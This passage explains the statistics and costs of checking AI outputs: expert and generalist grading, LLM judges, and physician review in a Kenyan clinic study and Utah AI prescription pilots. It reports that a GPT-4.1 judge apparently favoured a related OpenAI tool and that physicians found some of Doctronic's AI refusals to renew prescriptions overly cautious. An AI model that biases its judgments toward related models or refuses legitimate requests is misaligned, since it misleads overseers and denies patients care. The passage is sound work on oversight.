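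In a sound version of the scheme, experts also check a random share of the runs that generalists pass. To match 600 expert grades, generalists would grade about 1,010 runs, and experts would check the 33 or so that failed and about 225 that passed. This would cost $25,600 instead of $36,000. Experts would spend most of their time on runs that had already passed, and managers may be tempted to cut those checks.

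The scheme also depends on generalists grading the clear cases correctly, so a company should check their grades against experts' grades, as it does with a model judge's.

Experts can write a rubric for others to apply. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used a form of this approach in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics. Three physicians agreed on an example for every score on every rating scale, and a panel of 108 other physicians used the examples as reference points. The panel also had training by video call and regular office hours for questions. Because the panel members were physicians, the study doesn't show that people without medical training could have applied the scales.

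Because criteria tend to change as people grade, the experts should keep grading a random share of runs after they have written the rubric.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that in some domains a small specialised judge may be more reliable than an expensive general one. It gives this as a reason to divide queries among several judges according to their price and how much their scores vary.

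Cheap judges make testing many designs affordable. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* tested 4,480 judge designs on 400 instructions, then the best 1,200 on a larger set and the best 400 on all 3,548 instructions. The search took 4.65 million verdicts and cost about $2,100, compared with over $2 million for testing every design on a standard benchmark. The winning design still needs a test on new runs that experts have graded.

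**Better review screens.** If a clearer screen cut the reading time from 15 minutes to 10, the cost of a graded run would fall from $60 to about $41. That saves more than the support judge does under the one-in-20 rule, and it applies to every expert grade the company buys. But there is little evidence for this. hamel.dev's advice on laying out traces is based on experience and includes no measured times. A company can test this by timing reviewers on both screens and including some known failures among the runs, to check that reviewers don't miss more of them when they work faster. Showing reviewers a model's suggestions is a poor way to save time, as Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed.

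### Physicians rating clinic visits in Kenya

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It runs on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible errors, but the clinician makes every decision. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

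To compare the two groups, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits from nearly 40,000. The physicians rated the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. They didn't know which visits had involved the tool, or even that the study was about one. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, so the panel produced 7,053 ratings. The ratings would cost about $317,000 at $45 each, the price assumed for the support company.

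Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, a difference of about 5.5 percentage points. By these figures, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half.

Errors this common are relatively easy to compare. If the sample were split evenly between visits with and without the tool, and visits were independent, the margin of error on the difference in diagnostic errors would be about ±2.4 points. But Penda assigned the tool by clinician, and each clinician had about 53 rated visits. Even a correlation of 0.02 between visits to the same clinician would widen the margin to about ±3.5 points, which is still smaller than the measured difference.

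The physicians rated the notes without seeing the patients, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients responded to those calls.

The model judges found a larger benefit than the physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. If Penda had relied on GPT-4.1 alone, it would have overstated the effect on treatment errors by about 70%. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 favoured decisions that followed the tool's advice, because the judge and the tool were related OpenAI models.

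Penda had also audited an earlier version of the tool before the study. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases, 99 of which had enough documentation to grade, and found no unsafe output. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the unsafe rate at about 3%. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits, and Penda now records more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate would mean about 18 unsafe outputs a day. The audit was therefore enough to justify a closely watched trial, but it couldn't show that harm was rare.

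### Physicians checking AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. The AI chooses from preapproved options, and physician review loosens in three stages. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's description:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
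|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. More frequent reviews would reveal a problem sooner, but detecting rarer problems requires a larger sample.

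The price of the service helps explain the move to sampling. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician needed five minutes per case at $180 an hour, each review would cost $15. Two reviews would cost $30, or six months of a patient's fees, while reviewing a 10% sample once would cost an average of $1.50 per prescription.

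To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. One hundred patients are too few to test these targets well. Agreement on exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time would still have an 18% chance of meeting the agreement target. Zero serious adverse events among 100 patients would rule out rates above 3%, and zero among 500 would rule out rates above 0.6%.

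Physicians who approve a prescription see the AI's choice first, which may make them more likely to agree with it. If some of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's, the comparison would show how large this effect is. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases and what the clinicians saw.

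The error rates that the third stage can detect depend on how many prescriptions the AI issues. If it issued 1,000 a month, physicians would review 100, and a month with no errors found would rule out error rates above 3%. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the one-year pilot. Nine months with no errors found would rule out rates above about 0.33%.

The chance of detecting a specific rare error depends on how often it happens. If an error occurs five times, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one case, and the error would have to occur 29 times for that chance to reach 95%. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with harm that patients notice, but it does little for a patient who gets the wrong cream, sees no improvement and gives up.

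Outside reviewers could check Nolla's own grades. Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), allows it to share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors for validation. The contract also specifies that the state isn't endorsing the technology.

In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians agreed in 69% of those cases and called the rest overly cautious. Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, but that average gives an unnecessary referral, which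 takes up the patient's time, the same weight as a wrong renewal, which may cause harm.

When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. The first physician alone approved 91%, and the second review could only raise that figure because it covered only cases the first hadn't approved.

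According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, which give no figures, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, physicians' disagreements with the AI may partly reflect differences between physicians. But the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

Accounts of Doctronic's second phase also differ. Healthesystems, summarising the contract, describes a review of every decision for 1,000 patients after the first 250, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. If each patient has one renewal, finding no errors in all 1,000 decisions would rule out error rates above 0.3%, while finding none in a 10% sample of them would rule out only rates above 3%.
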